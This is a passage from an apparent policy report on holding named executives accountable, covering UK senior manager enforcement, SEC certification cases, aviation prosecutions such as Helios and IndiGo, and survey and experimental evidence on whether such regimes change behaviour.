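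In Britain, a prosecutor could consider a charge of recklessly or negligently endangering an aircraft or, if someone died, gross negligence manslaughter. Suppose the accountable manager of Ian Doyle's repair station had refused to pay for more inspectors, and an aircraft later crashed because of a loose hydraulic fitting. To prove manslaughter, the prosecutor would have to show that the manager owed the victims a duty of care, that the refusal helped cause their deaths, and that it was bad enough to be criminal even though other people had also handled the aircraft. The job title would help show what the manager was supposed to do, but it would not prove any of these points.

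This leaves a wide gap between losing an approval, which punishes everyone at the station, and a prosecution for manslaughter. A fine for failing to take reasonable steps would fill it. But managers might then be less willing to record that they had accepted a risk, and the safety review board depends on those records.

### Is it fair to blame one person for the work of many?

Abarca did not write the faulty code or decide alone to go ahead with the migration. An executive committee ran it, another senior manager shared responsibility for outsourcing, and the board had ultimate oversight. Thompson, who described the problem of many hands, would object to blaming Abarca merely because he was in charge of technology.

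That objection does little to weaken the PRA's case, because the case concerned what Abarca himself did or failed to do. He accepted the letter without enough checking and then vouched for it to the board. Others may also have been at fault, but that does not excuse his part. The PRA did not treat him as the sole cause of the outage, which would have been unfair.

Kay suggested going further, to strict liability, under which no amount of care would be a defence. In his view, the wrong lies in being in charge of an activity where wrongdoing took place, whether or not the executive knew. He would have trusted regulators to pursue only the worst cases.

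Strict liability would resolve Bailey's worry about box-ticking, since a file of checklists would no longer protect anyone. But it would also make managers guilty even if they had done everything a competent person could. Regulators might choose not to pursue them, but the managers would have to rely on that choice.

One defence of holding executives to account is that they agreed to it. A senior manager knows the responsibilities before taking the job and can turn it down. This makes it fair to demand an explanation when something goes wrong, and to apply a standard the manager knew about. But agreement does not justify every punishment. Imprisoning someone for a colleague's fraud would be unjust even if they had agreed to it. Agreement also justifies less if the statement of responsibilities is vague.

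Pay is a weaker justification. Abarca's income could reasonably include some compensation for the risk of a fine, and it seems fair that people who gain from a bank's success should lose something when they manage it badly. But being paid doesn't make someone blameworthy, and the argument doesn't apply to the volunteers who, as the Treasury noted, often fill senior posts at credit unions.

Abarca's control over the move is a better reason to blame him. He could have asked SABIS for an updated letter, told the board about the unfinished tests, or refused to give his attestation. None of these required him to understand every line of code. A junior engineer with the same doubts would have had much less power to delay the move.

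But even a chief information officer's control has limits. Sabadell had set its target of moving TSB by the end of 2017 before Abarca joined the bank. If he had asked SABIS all the right questions and received evasive answers, and the board had gone ahead despite his written warning, it would be hard to say that he had failed to take reasonable steps. Under strict liability he would still be guilty, while the people who overruled him might face no penalty if they were not named as accountable for technology.

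Luck is harder to remove from blame. Another bank's technology chief who accepted an equally weak letter would be just as careless as Abarca, but if the weekend went smoothly, he might never hear from a regulator. The PRA took the scale of the disruption into account when it set Abarca's fine, so the amount depended partly on how badly the weekend turned out.

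## How often named executives are punished

British regulators have imposed only a few fines on senior managers, including one on Carlos Abarca over the TSB migration. In the United States, the SEC rarely brings a case based on an officer's signature. Aviation authorities do not appear to publish comparable figures, so the evidence for aviation comes from individual disasters.

### The British record

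The FCA publishes yearly totals for all its enforcement work, but most figures on senior managers come from freedom of information requests. The FCA (2020) reported opening 34 investigations involving a senior manager in the regime's first four and a half years. It opened six more in 2021 up to mid-November, according to Portfolio Adviser's *65% of SMCR investigations still open* (2021). A later FCA reply lists 12 in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in 2024 up to the autumn. The law firm Ashurst obtained the next figures for its *A View From The Exchange* (2025), which counts seven between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them into chief executives. The total is at least 71 in just over nine years, in a regime that covers tens of thousands of firms.

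Most of these investigations end quietly. Two replies, FCA figures for 2016 to 2020 and the later ones from 2022 onwards, give the outcomes for senior managers:

| Outcome | 2016–2020 | January 2022 to autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine or public censure | 1 | 2 |
| Ban | 1 | 0 |
| Written undertaking | 1 | 0 |
| No formal enforcement action | 15 | 28 |
| Total | 18 | 30 |

In these two periods, 43 of the 48 cases (about 90%) closed without formal action. The figures exclude 2021 and the PRA's own cases, such as Abarca's.

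The FCA punishes individuals more often than this suggests, but its totals cover everyone it pursues, including insider dealers and people running unauthorised businesses. Linklaters reports that the FCA fined 18 people and issued 21 bans in its 2025/26 financial year. The FCA devotes over 75% of its enforcement work to financial crime, and in 2024 senior managers made up only about 7% of the individuals under investigation.

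Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, told a House of Lords committee that its enforcement staff had historically investigated "pretty much every case that comes in the door", according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2024). The FCA's chief executive wants no more than a third of cases to end without action. If the FCA used to open many weak cases, a high rate of closure without action partly reflects poor case selection. Ashurst found that FCA investigations of all kinds that closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted 62 months on average.

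Of the 23 senior managers under investigation in late 2024, the FCA listed 11 mainly for honesty and integrity, misleading statements or non-disclosure, and only six for "senior manager failings" or weak systems and controls. The regime's designers wanted to reach executives who let things go wrong in the areas they managed, but the FCA was more often investigating what executives had personally said or concealed.

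### Jes Staley's two cases

The best-known senior manager to face penalties is Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays. In June 2016 the bank received an anonymous letter that made allegations about him, among other matters, and he tried to find out who had written it. He had an obvious conflict of interest, and the regulators concluded that he should have left the matter to the compliance team.

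In 2018 the FCA and PRA fined the chief executive of Barclays £642,430 in their first case under the regime. Each regulator set its penalty at 10% of his relevant annual income, for a total of £917,800 before a 30% discount for settling early. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but not that he had lacked integrity. He would have lost his job if they had found a lack of integrity, according to BloombergQuint's *Barclays CEO Fined About $870,000 on Whistle-Blower Incident*. Tom Kirchmaier, a governance professor quoted in the report, called the fine "not much more than a very light warning".

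Barclays cut Staley's 2016 bonus by £500,000, almost as much as the fine, but the board kept him as chief executive, according to Financial Planning Today's *Barclays CEO package cut by £500k after whistleblowing fine*. The regulators also required the bank to report to them each year on its whistleblowing cases, and the senior managers in charge of its whistleblowing system to vouch personally that it was sound. Counting only fines leaves out these requirements, which may have helped later whistleblowers more than the fine did.

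The second case concerned Staley's friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In October 2019 Staley approved a letter in which Barclays told the FCA that the two men did not have a close relationship and that their contact had ended well before he joined the bank. Emails showed that he had called Epstein one of his "most cherished" friends, and that they had been in touch in the days before Barclays announced his appointment. The FCA decided to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts in finance.

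Staley challenged the decision at the Upper Tribunal, the court that hears such cases. In June 2025 the tribunal agreed that he had acted recklessly and upheld the ban, according to the FCA (2025). The tribunal reduced the fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had withheld shares that he might otherwise have received. Barclays' *Findings of the Regulatory Decisions Committee* (2023) puts the awards he lost at £17.8 million, about 16 times the final fine. Of that, £14.3 million still depended on performance conditions, so he might not have received the full amount.

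Staley therefore lost far more through his employer's decision than through the regulator's fine, although the bank acted only after the FCA had published its findings. The case took nearly six years from the letter to the ban. Like the first case, it concerned his own conduct. The FCA's case against Carlos Fuenmayor of BancTrust also concerned his own conduct. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* presents it as part of a trend towards punishing senior managers who fail to disclose important information. Abarca's case came closest to being about poor oversight, but it too centred on his own assurance to the board.

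### Officer certification in the United States

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion, and many people considered the case against him strong. The indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, combined false certification with conspiracy, fraud and money laundering. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, according to PBS. Five of them had been chief financial officers, and CNN/Money (2005) reported that all five testified against Scrushy.

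On 28 June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted Scrushy of all 36 counts, CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reported. To convict him of false certification, jurors had to be sure he knew the reports were false, and the main witnesses on that point had all admitted taking part in the fraud. Four years later, an Alabama judge, applying the lower standard of proof in a shareholders' civil suit, held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

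The SEC does not face the criminal standard of proof, but it seldom relies on certification either. The law professor Marc Steinberg and his co-author A.B. Steinberg examined the SEC's record of enforcing the rule behind the section 302 certification, in both court cases and the agency's own proceedings. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, found that enforcement against officers of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, was "nearly nonexistent". Their summary of the study, the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle*, gives the main counts:

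| Type of action | Number |
|---|---|
| Against chief executives or finance chiefs over certification, 2020–2024 | Fewer than 24 |
| For knowing misconduct, with certification as the only charge, since the rule began | Apparently 1 |
| For negligence, with certification as the only charge, since the rule began | 0 |

In nearly all the cases, the SEC added the certification charge to a claim that the officer had committed fraud or helped someone else commit it. Most of the officers worked for small companies. The SEC has settled many certification claims based on negligence, but it will also accuse officers of fraud if they refuse to settle. In practice, this lets both sides settle on the certification charge as a milder offence.

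Steinberg and Steinberg see this as a deliberate policy of leaving the executives of large companies alone. They point out that the SEC brought 784 enforcement actions in the 2023 financial year and 583 in 2024. Those totals include many cases unrelated to company accounts, so the comparison is of limited value. Nobody knows how many false certifications went unpunished. Steinberg and Steinberg also argue that the rule covers negligence. But officers certify a report's accuracy only to the best of their knowledge, so a negligence case would probably have to focus on the company's controls.

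A contested case can take years, as *SEC v. Jensen* did. In June 2011 the SEC accused Peter Jensen, the former chief executive of the Californian company Basin Water, and his finance chief of inflating the company's revenue. After a two-week trial without a jury, a judge found them not liable on any claim, according to the SEC's *Court Finds Defendants Not Liable in Financial Fraud Case* (2014).

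The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated that judgment in *U.S. SEC v. Jensen* (2016). It held that the SEC can act against officers who sign a false certification as well as those who fail to sign one. It also settled, for the western states it covers, that officers may have to repay their bonuses under section 304 even if the misconduct behind a restatement was not their own.

The case ended in 2017, when the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ordered Jensen to pay a $130,000 penalty and reimburse $1,551,077 to a trust for the defunct company (*Securities and Exchange Commission v. Peter L Jensen et al*). He consented to the judgment without admitting or denying the allegations. The reimbursement, presumably under section 304, was about 12 times the penalty, so recovering executives' pay may be a greater threat than fining them over their signatures.

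### Helios and IndiGo

On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus for Athens with its cabin pressure control set to manual. The cabin did not pressurise, the pilots lost consciousness, and the aircraft flew on until it ran out of fuel and crashed in Greece, killing all 121 people on board. Greek investigators found that the crew had failed to notice the setting, and also criticised the airline's management and the Cypriot regulator's oversight.

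Cyprus prosecuted the airline and four of its officials, including the chairman and the chief executive. In December 2011 the court acquitted them, because it found no causal link between the alleged negligence and the crash. Four months later, a court in Athens convicted the chief executive, the operations manager, the former chief pilot and the chief engineer of manslaughter, and sentenced each to ten years in prison. An appeal court upheld three of the convictions in 2013, but let the men pay money instead of serving their sentences.

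Two courts reached opposite conclusions about largely the same managers and the same crash. The problem was causation. A weak safety culture may make a fatal mistake more likely, but it is hard to prove that better management would have made this crew check the control. Prosecutors in both countries relied on the general criminal law.

India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), acted much faster against IndiGo, the country's largest airline. IndiGo had not planned its winter schedule adequately around new limits on pilots' working hours that had come into force. The aviation minister told parliament that the airline's daily flights fell to 706 on 5 December 2025. A few days later, with its schedule recovering, it was operating more than 1,800 flights a day.

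The DGCA issued its orders within six weeks. The airline's operating company listed them in InterGlobe Aviation's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026):

| Who | Action by the DGCA |
|---|---|
| The airline | Penalties of 222 million rupees, and a 500 million rupee bank guarantee, released as it makes reforms |
| Chief executive | A caution for inadequate overall oversight |
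| Accountable manager, who was the chief operating officer | A warning for failing to assess the effect of the schedule and the new limits |
| Senior vice president in charge of the operations control centre | A warning, and an order that the airline relieve him of his duties and give him no accountable position |
| Three other managers | Warnings |

The penalties equalled about 0.31% of the airline's annual profit, according to Travel Tomorrow (2026). Neither of the top two executives had to pay anything or leave his post. Free Press Journal reported that both received letters warning of harsher personal measures, possibly including licence suspensions, if the failures recurred.

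Pieter Elbers, IndiGo's chief executive, resigned in March 2026, citing personal reasons (Varghese, *IndiGo CEO Pieter Elbers resigns with immediate effect*). The crisis may have contributed to his departure, but the DGCA had not demanded it.

The accountable manager received a sterner rebuke than the chief executive, so the title had some effect. But the DGCA imposed its most severe personal measure on the senior vice president, who ranked below them both. He may have deserved it, since he ran the control centre, but he probably had less power than his superiors to hire pilots or shrink the schedule.

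### What makes a sanction deter

An executive who is tempted to cut a corner can weigh the gain against what it might cost. A simple version of that cost is:

**Expected personal cost = chance of sanction × (unreimbursed fine + lost career)**

"Lost career" means the income that the executive would give up because of a ban, a dismissal or a damaged reputation.

Suppose Helen Price, the head of retail banking at the invented bank, can earn a £50,000 bonus by launching a savings product before her staff finish checking it. If regulators punished her, she would pay a £60,000 fine and earn £120,000 less a year for ten years. Her total loss would be £1.26 million.

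She is unlikely to suffer that loss. Assume that regulators investigate one in 20 managers who behave this way, and punish one in ten of those they investigate, close to the FCA's record. The chance of sanction is then 0.5%:

0.005 × (£60,000 + £1,200,000) = £6,300

The bonus is worth about eight times the expected cost of a sanction. Doubling the fine would add £300 to that cost, while doubling the chance of sanction would add £6,300. For the expected cost to match the bonus, regulators would need to raise the chance of sanction to about 4% or the fine to £8.8 million.

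The sum leaves out the cost of being investigated. If five years under suspicion cost Price £200,000 in missed promotions, the one-in-20 chance of an investigation would add £10,000, which is more than the expected cost of the sanction. But a careful manager may be investigated too, so the threat makes Price more careful only to the extent that care reduces her chance of being investigated or punished. If regulators choose their targets mainly by how badly things turned out, some of the threat does nothing to make her more careful.

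Executives do not know these probabilities and may badly misjudge them. A single famous case, such as Staley's, could worry them more than the statistics justify. The formula also omits shame and professional pride, which may restrain some people even if the chance of a fine is tiny.

### Who pays the fine?

A fine deters an executive less if the company or an insurer pays it. FCA rules therefore prohibit a firm from paying a penalty that the regulator imposes on an employee or director, or arranging insurance to cover it, and the PRA has similar rules. Insurance can still cover the cost of defending a case, which may exceed the fine if the investigation lasts five years.

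American companies can usually pay their officers' legal costs as well. Officers who settle with the SEC normally have to promise not to recover the penalty from their company or its insurer. The federal appeals court in New York held in *Cohen v. Viray* (2010) that a company could not reimburse officers for bonuses they must repay under section 304. European and British aviation rules do not specify who may pay an accountable manager's fine, so that depends on general law.

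Reimbursing Price's fine in full would reduce her expected cost only from £6,300 to £6,000, because most of her loss would come from the damage to her career. The ban on reimbursement matters more to an executive near retirement, who has little future income to lose. A company could also get round the ban by giving a loyal executive a generous leaving payment or a well-paid advisory post, and it would be hard to prove that the money was compensation for the fine.

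### Executives appointed to take the blame

Some companies have used this kind of bargain to protect the people at the top. The criminologist John Braithwaite interviewed pharmaceutical executives for *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1984), and some described a colleague as the "vice-president responsible for going to jail". These companies had arranged their lines of responsibility so that this person would be the obvious one for the authorities to punish. Candidates had to accept that risk to get the promotion, and those who served without mishap could expect to move to a safer vice-presidency.

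Braithwaite relied on what executives in one industry told him more than 40 years ago. Their accounts establish that some companies did this, but not how many. The phrase may also have been partly a dark joke. Still, the arrangement follows easily from the deterrence formula, because a company can carry on as before if it pays someone enough to accept the risk.

A law that names executives could make it easier to shift blame if it let the company choose anyone it liked. The UK's list of senior roles and aviation's requirement that the executive have authority over money both limit that choice, but neither fully prevents blame-shifting. Non-executive directors of British banks, for example, told a researcher writing for the Risk Coalition that they feared executives would blame them in a future crisis.

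Counting punished executives cannot show whether they made the decisions they were punished for. A regulator could build an impressive record by convicting a designated scapegoat every year while the people who made the decisions went unpunished.

### Are the rules toothless, or do they work earlier?

A regulator that punishes few people may be failing to enforce the rules, or it may be correcting problems before punishment becomes necessary. The British figures fit both explanations, because the FCA's "no formal enforcement action" includes cases with too little evidence of a breach and cases handled another way, such as through supervisory action. That action could have been as strong as persuading a manager to resign or making a bank rebuild its controls, or as weak as sending the manager a mild letter.

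Supervision is a more convincing explanation in some regimes than in others. British financial regulators and aviation inspectors have many ways to apply pressure without a formal case against an individual. The SEC does not approve chief executives or supervise how they run their companies. It can question a company about its reports, but this gives it much less influence over the officers. The near-absence of SEC cases at the largest companies therefore looks more like weak enforcement, though it could also mean that those companies' reports contain fewer serious errors or that their lawyers are better at resisting the SEC.

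The FCA could reduce the uncertainty by sorting the 43 cases it closed into those with insufficient evidence, those it dropped for lack of time or priority, and those it passed to supervisors. For the last group, it would need to record what the supervisors required and whether the same firm broke similar rules again. If most of those cases led to real changes and few firms reoffended, prevention would be the better explanation.

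A review of firms' breaches would be a better test of quiet supervision than a review of investigations into managers, because it would include managers whom nobody investigated. The FCA fined 16 firms in 2024/25 and seven in 2025/26. For each case, it could publish which senior manager was responsible for the area, whether that person had taken reasonable steps, and whether they lost pay, left the job or took another senior post elsewhere. If managers who had neglected their duties usually kept their bonuses and careers, it would be hard to argue that quiet supervision held them to account.

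Applications that firms withdraw would help measure the effect of vetting if regulators recorded whether each candidate dropped out because of the regulator's questions or for an unrelated reason. In the United States, researchers could start with restatements caused by misconduct and check how often the SEC made the officers repay their bonuses. In aviation, they could check how much firms spent on staff and repairs after inspectors warned their accountable managers, and whether inspectors found the same faults on their next visit.

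## Did senior managers in banks behave differently?

If supervisors correct problems quietly, bankers should behave better even though regulators punish few of them. Most senior managers in British banks say they behave better. They report clearer duties, more careful decisions and better handovers, along with more caution and more paperwork. But nobody appears to have tested whether the SM&CR reduced misconduct or losses.

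### The surveys and interviews

Almost all the evidence comes from asking people in the industry. In 2019 the FCA interviewed staff at banks and building societies for its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, but did not check their answers against the firms' documents. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed its members with the law firm Ashurst for *SMCR evolution and reform* (2019). The Prudential Regulation Authority sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers in early 2020, with one part for a senior manager and another for the team that ran the regime.

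Academic studies came later. Hickman and Brener (2025), in *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, interviewed people who had implemented the regime or were subject to it. Kokkinis and Keller (2026), in *Organisational culture in UK finance at a crossroads*, asked about culture in general, so their interviews can be used to check the more specific studies.

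In *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) studied Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime, which the Financial Accountability Regime has since replaced. They combined a survey with interviews of accountable executives and the people who reported to them.

| Study | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| FCA | 45 people at 15 firms | Senior managers understood what they answered for, but junior staff had changed less |
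| UK Finance | Almost 60 senior managers, more than 25 banks | Managers were more aware of their responsibilities and more cautious |
| PRA | 120 firms | About 95% saw better behaviour in the industry |
| Hickman and Brener | Senior industry insiders | Records and accountability improved, but views on culture differed |
| Kokkinis and Keller | 29 managers, regulators and others | Chief executives still held great power, and directors seldom challenged them |
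| Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh | 41 interviews at 15 organisations, plus a survey | Executives felt more accountable and took more care |

### What managers say they do differently

The clearest improvement is in handovers. The PRA asked firms how the regime had affected 11 areas of their work, including these:

| Area | Firms reporting a positive effect |
|---|---|
| Handovers | 94% |
| Compliance and ethics training | 85% |
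| Clarity of board responsibilities | 79% |
| Culture | 71% |
| Misconduct reporting | 61% |
| Whistleblowing procedures | 47% |
| Retention of staff | 17% |

Handovers and training score highest, and a firm can improve both by following a procedure. The regime requires firms to brief incoming senior managers, so the 94% partly measures compliance. It is still more believable than the figure for culture, because a firm can easily check whether a departing manager left a handover note. If Sanjay Mehta left the invented bank before it moved its accounts, his successor would probably now receive a list of unfinished tests. Nobody has measured how often such a list prevents a failure.

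In the PRA survey, 94% of senior managers said behaviour in the industry had changed for the better, but only 83% said the same of their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues. Another 14% saw no change in those practices. Some of the respondents who did not credit the regime said they had already put a lot of emphasis on individual accountability.

Hickman and Brener's participants all appeared to agree that firms documented decisions better and that accountability had increased. Canestrari-Soh (2021) reported in *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* that executives in Australia settled problems faster once they knew who was responsible for them, and that they consulted their risk and compliance teams more.

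The findings on committees are mixed. Canestrari-Soh found signs of less groupthink in Australian banks, because members knew that individuals, not the committee, would have to answer for decisions. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had hoped for this effect when it complained of bankers who hid behind collective decisions.

Kokkinis and Keller's interviews in Britain, from July 2022 to October 2023, are less encouraging. They found that independent directors tended to go along with the chief executive. A former head of an insurance company described meetings in which everyone would say "yes, yes. Great idea, boss". Other interviewees described "rain makers" who kept their jobs despite appalling behaviour because they brought in so much money. Kokkinis and Keller did not ask whether boards were even more docile before the regime began in 2016, so it may have helped. But six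 years later, challenging the boss was still not normal at the interviewees' firms.

When a money-laundering scandal broke at the Australian bank Westpac in late 2019, its chief executive and chairman left, and other banks reviewed their own controls and spent more on them. According to Canestrari-Soh, executives feared the same consequences for themselves, which made it possible to approve spending that banks might previously have refused. The scandal would surely have worried rival banks even without an accountability law, though perhaps less. In Britain, the FCA found that firms had tightened the process for approving new products and businesses.

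The change seems to weaken further down the organisation. Sheedy argues in *Before the horse has bolted* that subordinates copy executives who take more care, until the behaviour becomes part of the culture. The British studies offer limited support for this. Many firms could not explain to the FCA what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their business, and most could not show that their way of assessing certified staff worked. UK Finance also found less evidence of change among other staff than among senior managers, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks and their senior figures*.

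The Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body, asked staff at its member firms whether senior leaders took responsibility, "especially if things go wrong". The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019, according to the PRA. These answers deserve more weight than the managers' own because the employees were judging someone else. However, the group of firms surveyed grew over time, so part of the increase may reflect who took part.

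### What the PRA's records add

The PRA's own data were less favourable to the regime than the survey. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events that led them to cut the bonus or other variable pay of someone responsible. The PRA could not show that the SM&CR had made these cuts larger or more frequent. Its rules on adjusting pay predated the regime, and firms told it they usually treated a manager's responsibilities as one of many factors in an appraisal.

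Firms reported very little misconduct. In about four and a half years, they notified the PRA of 16 cases in which they had disciplined senior managers for breaking the conduct rules, and 104 involving certified staff. These firms had about 7,850 senior management functions, so they reported disciplining roughly one senior manager a year for every 2,200 functions.

The number of conduct rule breaches that firms reported could mean that senior managers behaved very well, but it is low compared with the pay cuts. The two sets of figures cover different periods, though, and a bank can reduce someone's pay after a loss without finding a breach. Still, the PRA thought the number of notifications "modest" and planned to remind firms of their duty to report.

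In the year to September 2020, firms applied for 1,360 approvals and withdrew 98 applications, about 7%. The PRA had never formally rejected a candidate. Since the regime began, it had approved 24 people for a limited time and nobody subject to conditions, although the Commission had recommended both options.

Some of the withdrawals may reflect effective vetting. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, noted that any doubt about a candidate's fitness might lead the firm to withdraw early. She was more critical of enforcement. Regulators had then fined only one senior manager under the regime, and she feared they were wasting a good design. But she acknowledged that there might be few cases because behaviour had improved.

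She and Brener later put the question to insiders, who were divided. Some thought the lack of cases undermined the regime, while others thought its main purpose was to prevent trouble. The interviewees cared about enforcement mainly as a signal. They recalled that firms had worked intensely to make the regime work in 2016, and that regulators' attention had since moved elsewhere. If they are right, surveys from 2019 and 2020 may have measured the effect near its peak. Canestrari-Soh similarly warned that the Australian effect could fade as bankers forgot the scandals.

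The PRA's supervisors use the regime in their daily work. In an internal 2019 survey, about 70% said it had helped them hold individuals to account. After important meetings, they increasingly asked the bank to name the senior manager who would deal with each risk. This has changed how supervision works, whatever its effect on the risks.

### Caution, paperwork and lawyers

Half of the firms in the PRA survey said the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. Some blamed uncertainty about how much they were supposed to document. UK Finance's respondents also reported more caution. A companion article, UK Finance's *SMCR*, reports that some of them thought the regime had become too complex and had encouraged people to record decisions instead of thinking about culture as a whole.

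More caution is not necessarily bad. Parliament created the regime after banks had taken disastrous risks, and Freshfields' *UK Finance report on the impact of the Senior Managers and Certification* describes the added caution as unsurprising. The FCA did not regard tighter control of new products as a bad outcome if firms struck the right balance. Judging that balance would require knowing which products banks had dropped. A survey would not be enough, because a bank that refused a reckless loan and one that refused a sound loan to an unusual customer would both report that they had become more cautious.

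Hickman and Brener report in *Accountability in UK Financial Services* that some interviewees described managers who felt compelled to "lawyer up" or avoid risk because they feared personal liability. Others said that the regime had made decisions more conscientious. The same kind of document can be conscientious or defensive. A note in which Mehta records why he accepted the test results could help a colleague spot a mistake before the accounts move, but it protects only Mehta if he writes it afterwards with a lawyer's help.

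The FCA's interviews suggest why managers might want such protection. Many were unsure what "reasonable steps" meant in their own business and wanted the regulator to tell them. The FCA replied that no list could cover every situation. Keller and Kokkinis (2022) had warned in a legal analysis, *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms*, that firms which saw enforcement as rigid might reduce culture to box-ticking. In their later interviews, people described firms constantly trying to formalise the regime in this way.

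Lawyers also affect what firms tell one another in regulatory references. Hickman and Brener's interviewees said that employees sometimes threatened legal action over negative comments, so some firms wrote references too vague to be useful. But 85% of firms told the PRA that the references they received were always or mostly good enough to help them judge a candidate. The PRA worried that firms might be treating a single adverse comment as a reason never to hire someone.

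There is less sign of lasting fear. Some firms told the FCA that an early "culture of fear" had largely gone by 2019. In Australia, Sheedy reported early findings that executives who felt more accountable were not under excessive stress. Stress was instead associated with a gap between a bank's claimed culture and its actual one.

### The shortage of candidates that did not arrive

The interviews mostly contradict critics' predictions, made before the regime began, that good people would refuse senior posts or demand extra pay for the risk. Hickman and Brener were surprised to hear that the regime had had little effect on recruitment and retention, and their interviewees did not support the stories of "danger money". Canestrari-Soh found little evidence of recruitment trouble in Australia. In the PRA survey, 83% of firms said that the regime had not made any senior role difficult to fill.

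The remaining firms had trouble filling particular jobs. A few mentioned the head of operations, whose duties are very broad, and the chief risk officer. Others thought fewer people were willing to become non-executive directors, who take on personal exposure for a part-time role. Firms also found it harder to recruit from technology companies, partly because people there are unfamiliar with the regime and partly because their skills are in high demand.

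These answers come from employers, who may never hear from a person who decides not to apply. A bank can also fill every post by choosing safer candidates. Several people told the PRA that firms might be tempted to replace a senior manager with someone from a similar background, to make approval easier. The PRA had no data to confirm or dismiss this. So the prediction of a general shortage looks wrong, but banks may be choosing from a narrower range of people.

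Slow approvals caused more definite problems. Hickman described a backlog of applications, and she and Brener later heard that candidates from abroad or from less regulated industries often faced long waits. These delays disrupted succession plans and could leave a firm without a leader in an important area. The delays came from how regulators handled applications, not from unwillingness to serve, so they could be shortened without weakening anyone's accountability.

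### Why the self-reports are weak evidence

Nearly everyone who answered these surveys had a reason to give a particular answer. A bank that tells its regulator the rules have not improved its behaviour is either admitting a failure or criticising the regulator. The PRA acknowledged that its survey of firms it supervised was difficult to interpret.

An earlier poll was much less favourable. The consultancy Duff & Phelps questioned nearly 200 senior finance executives around the regime's first anniversary in March 2017. According to FF News' *Increased Personal Liability has been good for the UK Financial Services*, 55% thought the regime had had a positive effect and 15% a negative one. The gap between this 55% and the PRA's 95% suggests that the result depends heavily on who is asked, when, and by whom. It does not show how much of the 95% came from politeness to the regulator, because the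 earlier poll had different respondents and the regime was newer.

The answers about staff certification changed even more. In 2020, 86% of firms told the PRA that certification was always or mostly effective in improving the conduct of staff below senior manager. In 2025, most respondents to the Treasury's consultation, many of them firms and trade bodies, wanted to remove it from the law. Experience may have changed their minds, but firms also had a reason to answer favourably in 2020, when they were describing their own compliance to a supervisor, and a chance to get rid of a cost in 2025.

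Reid objects in *A recent PRA report on SMCR provides feedback on the regime* that the PRA's sample covered less than 10% of the 1,500 firms it regulates, but this is a minor problem. A sample of 120 can be quite informative if it is well balanced, and 86% of the firms the PRA invited took part. Replies from all 1,500 would not have removed the firms' reason to please their regulator.

The Australian study is stronger, because university researchers asked the questions and included the accountable executives' staff. Its survey also measured "felt accountability", or how much people expect to have to justify their actions. Sheedy reported that this was highest among executives banks had registered as accountable persons. But registered executives hold the most senior jobs, and would probably feel more accountable than their subordinates under any system.

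Other reforms took effect in the same years. British regulators made banks defer bonuses and cap them relative to salary, and *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* examines how these requirements affected pay at six large UK banks from 2014 to 2019. The largest banks also had to separate their high-street business from riskier investment banking. Most firms told the FCA they had begun trying to change their culture before the SM&CR started, because of past misconduct, the separation of their businesses and the rules on pay. In Australia, a royal commission was publicly exposing misconduct when the accountability law came into force, so an executive who became more careful in 2018 might have been responding to the law, the commission or press coverage.

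To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare banks under the regime with similar banks outside it, before and after it began, using a measure such as customer compensation, misconduct fines or trading losses. No such study appears to exist for the British or Australian regime.

Yerramilli (2025) compared UK and EU banks to study a related rule, the cap on bankers' bonuses. Britain inherited the cap from the European Union and abolished it in October 2023, while EU banks remained subject to it. The cap had restricted pay at UK banks but not, on average, at EU banks, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) and Yerramilli's presentation. After Britain abolished the cap, UK banks did not show a significant increase in credit risk or in the risk of extreme losses, but they borrowed more relative to their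 capital, and their share prices moved more strongly with the market.

Yerramilli suggested that tighter regulation since the financial crisis might be limiting how much risk bankers can take. That regulation includes both the SM&CR and the rules on capital, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

The same method could be applied to the accountability laws, but with difficulty. APRA, Australia's banking regulator, records that the regime began on 1 July 2018 for large banks and a year later for medium and small ones, so the smaller banks could serve as a comparison group for those 12 months. A year is short, though, because misconduct often takes several years to come to light. The royal commission also put the largest banks under the most pressure during that period. A comparison of British and European banks from March 2016 would be complicated by the Brexit referendum three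 months later.

If managers under the regime look harder for problems, recorded misconduct may rise at first even as actual misconduct falls. Researchers could partly avoid this distortion by dating each case to when the conduct took place rather than when the bank found it.

### What laboratory experiments add

Psychology experiments can provide the comparison group that the banking studies lack. In a typical experiment, researchers tell randomly chosen participants that they will have to justify their judgements, and tell the others nothing.

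In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research and concluded that accountability often does not improve judgement and can make it worse. It encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reach their decisions.

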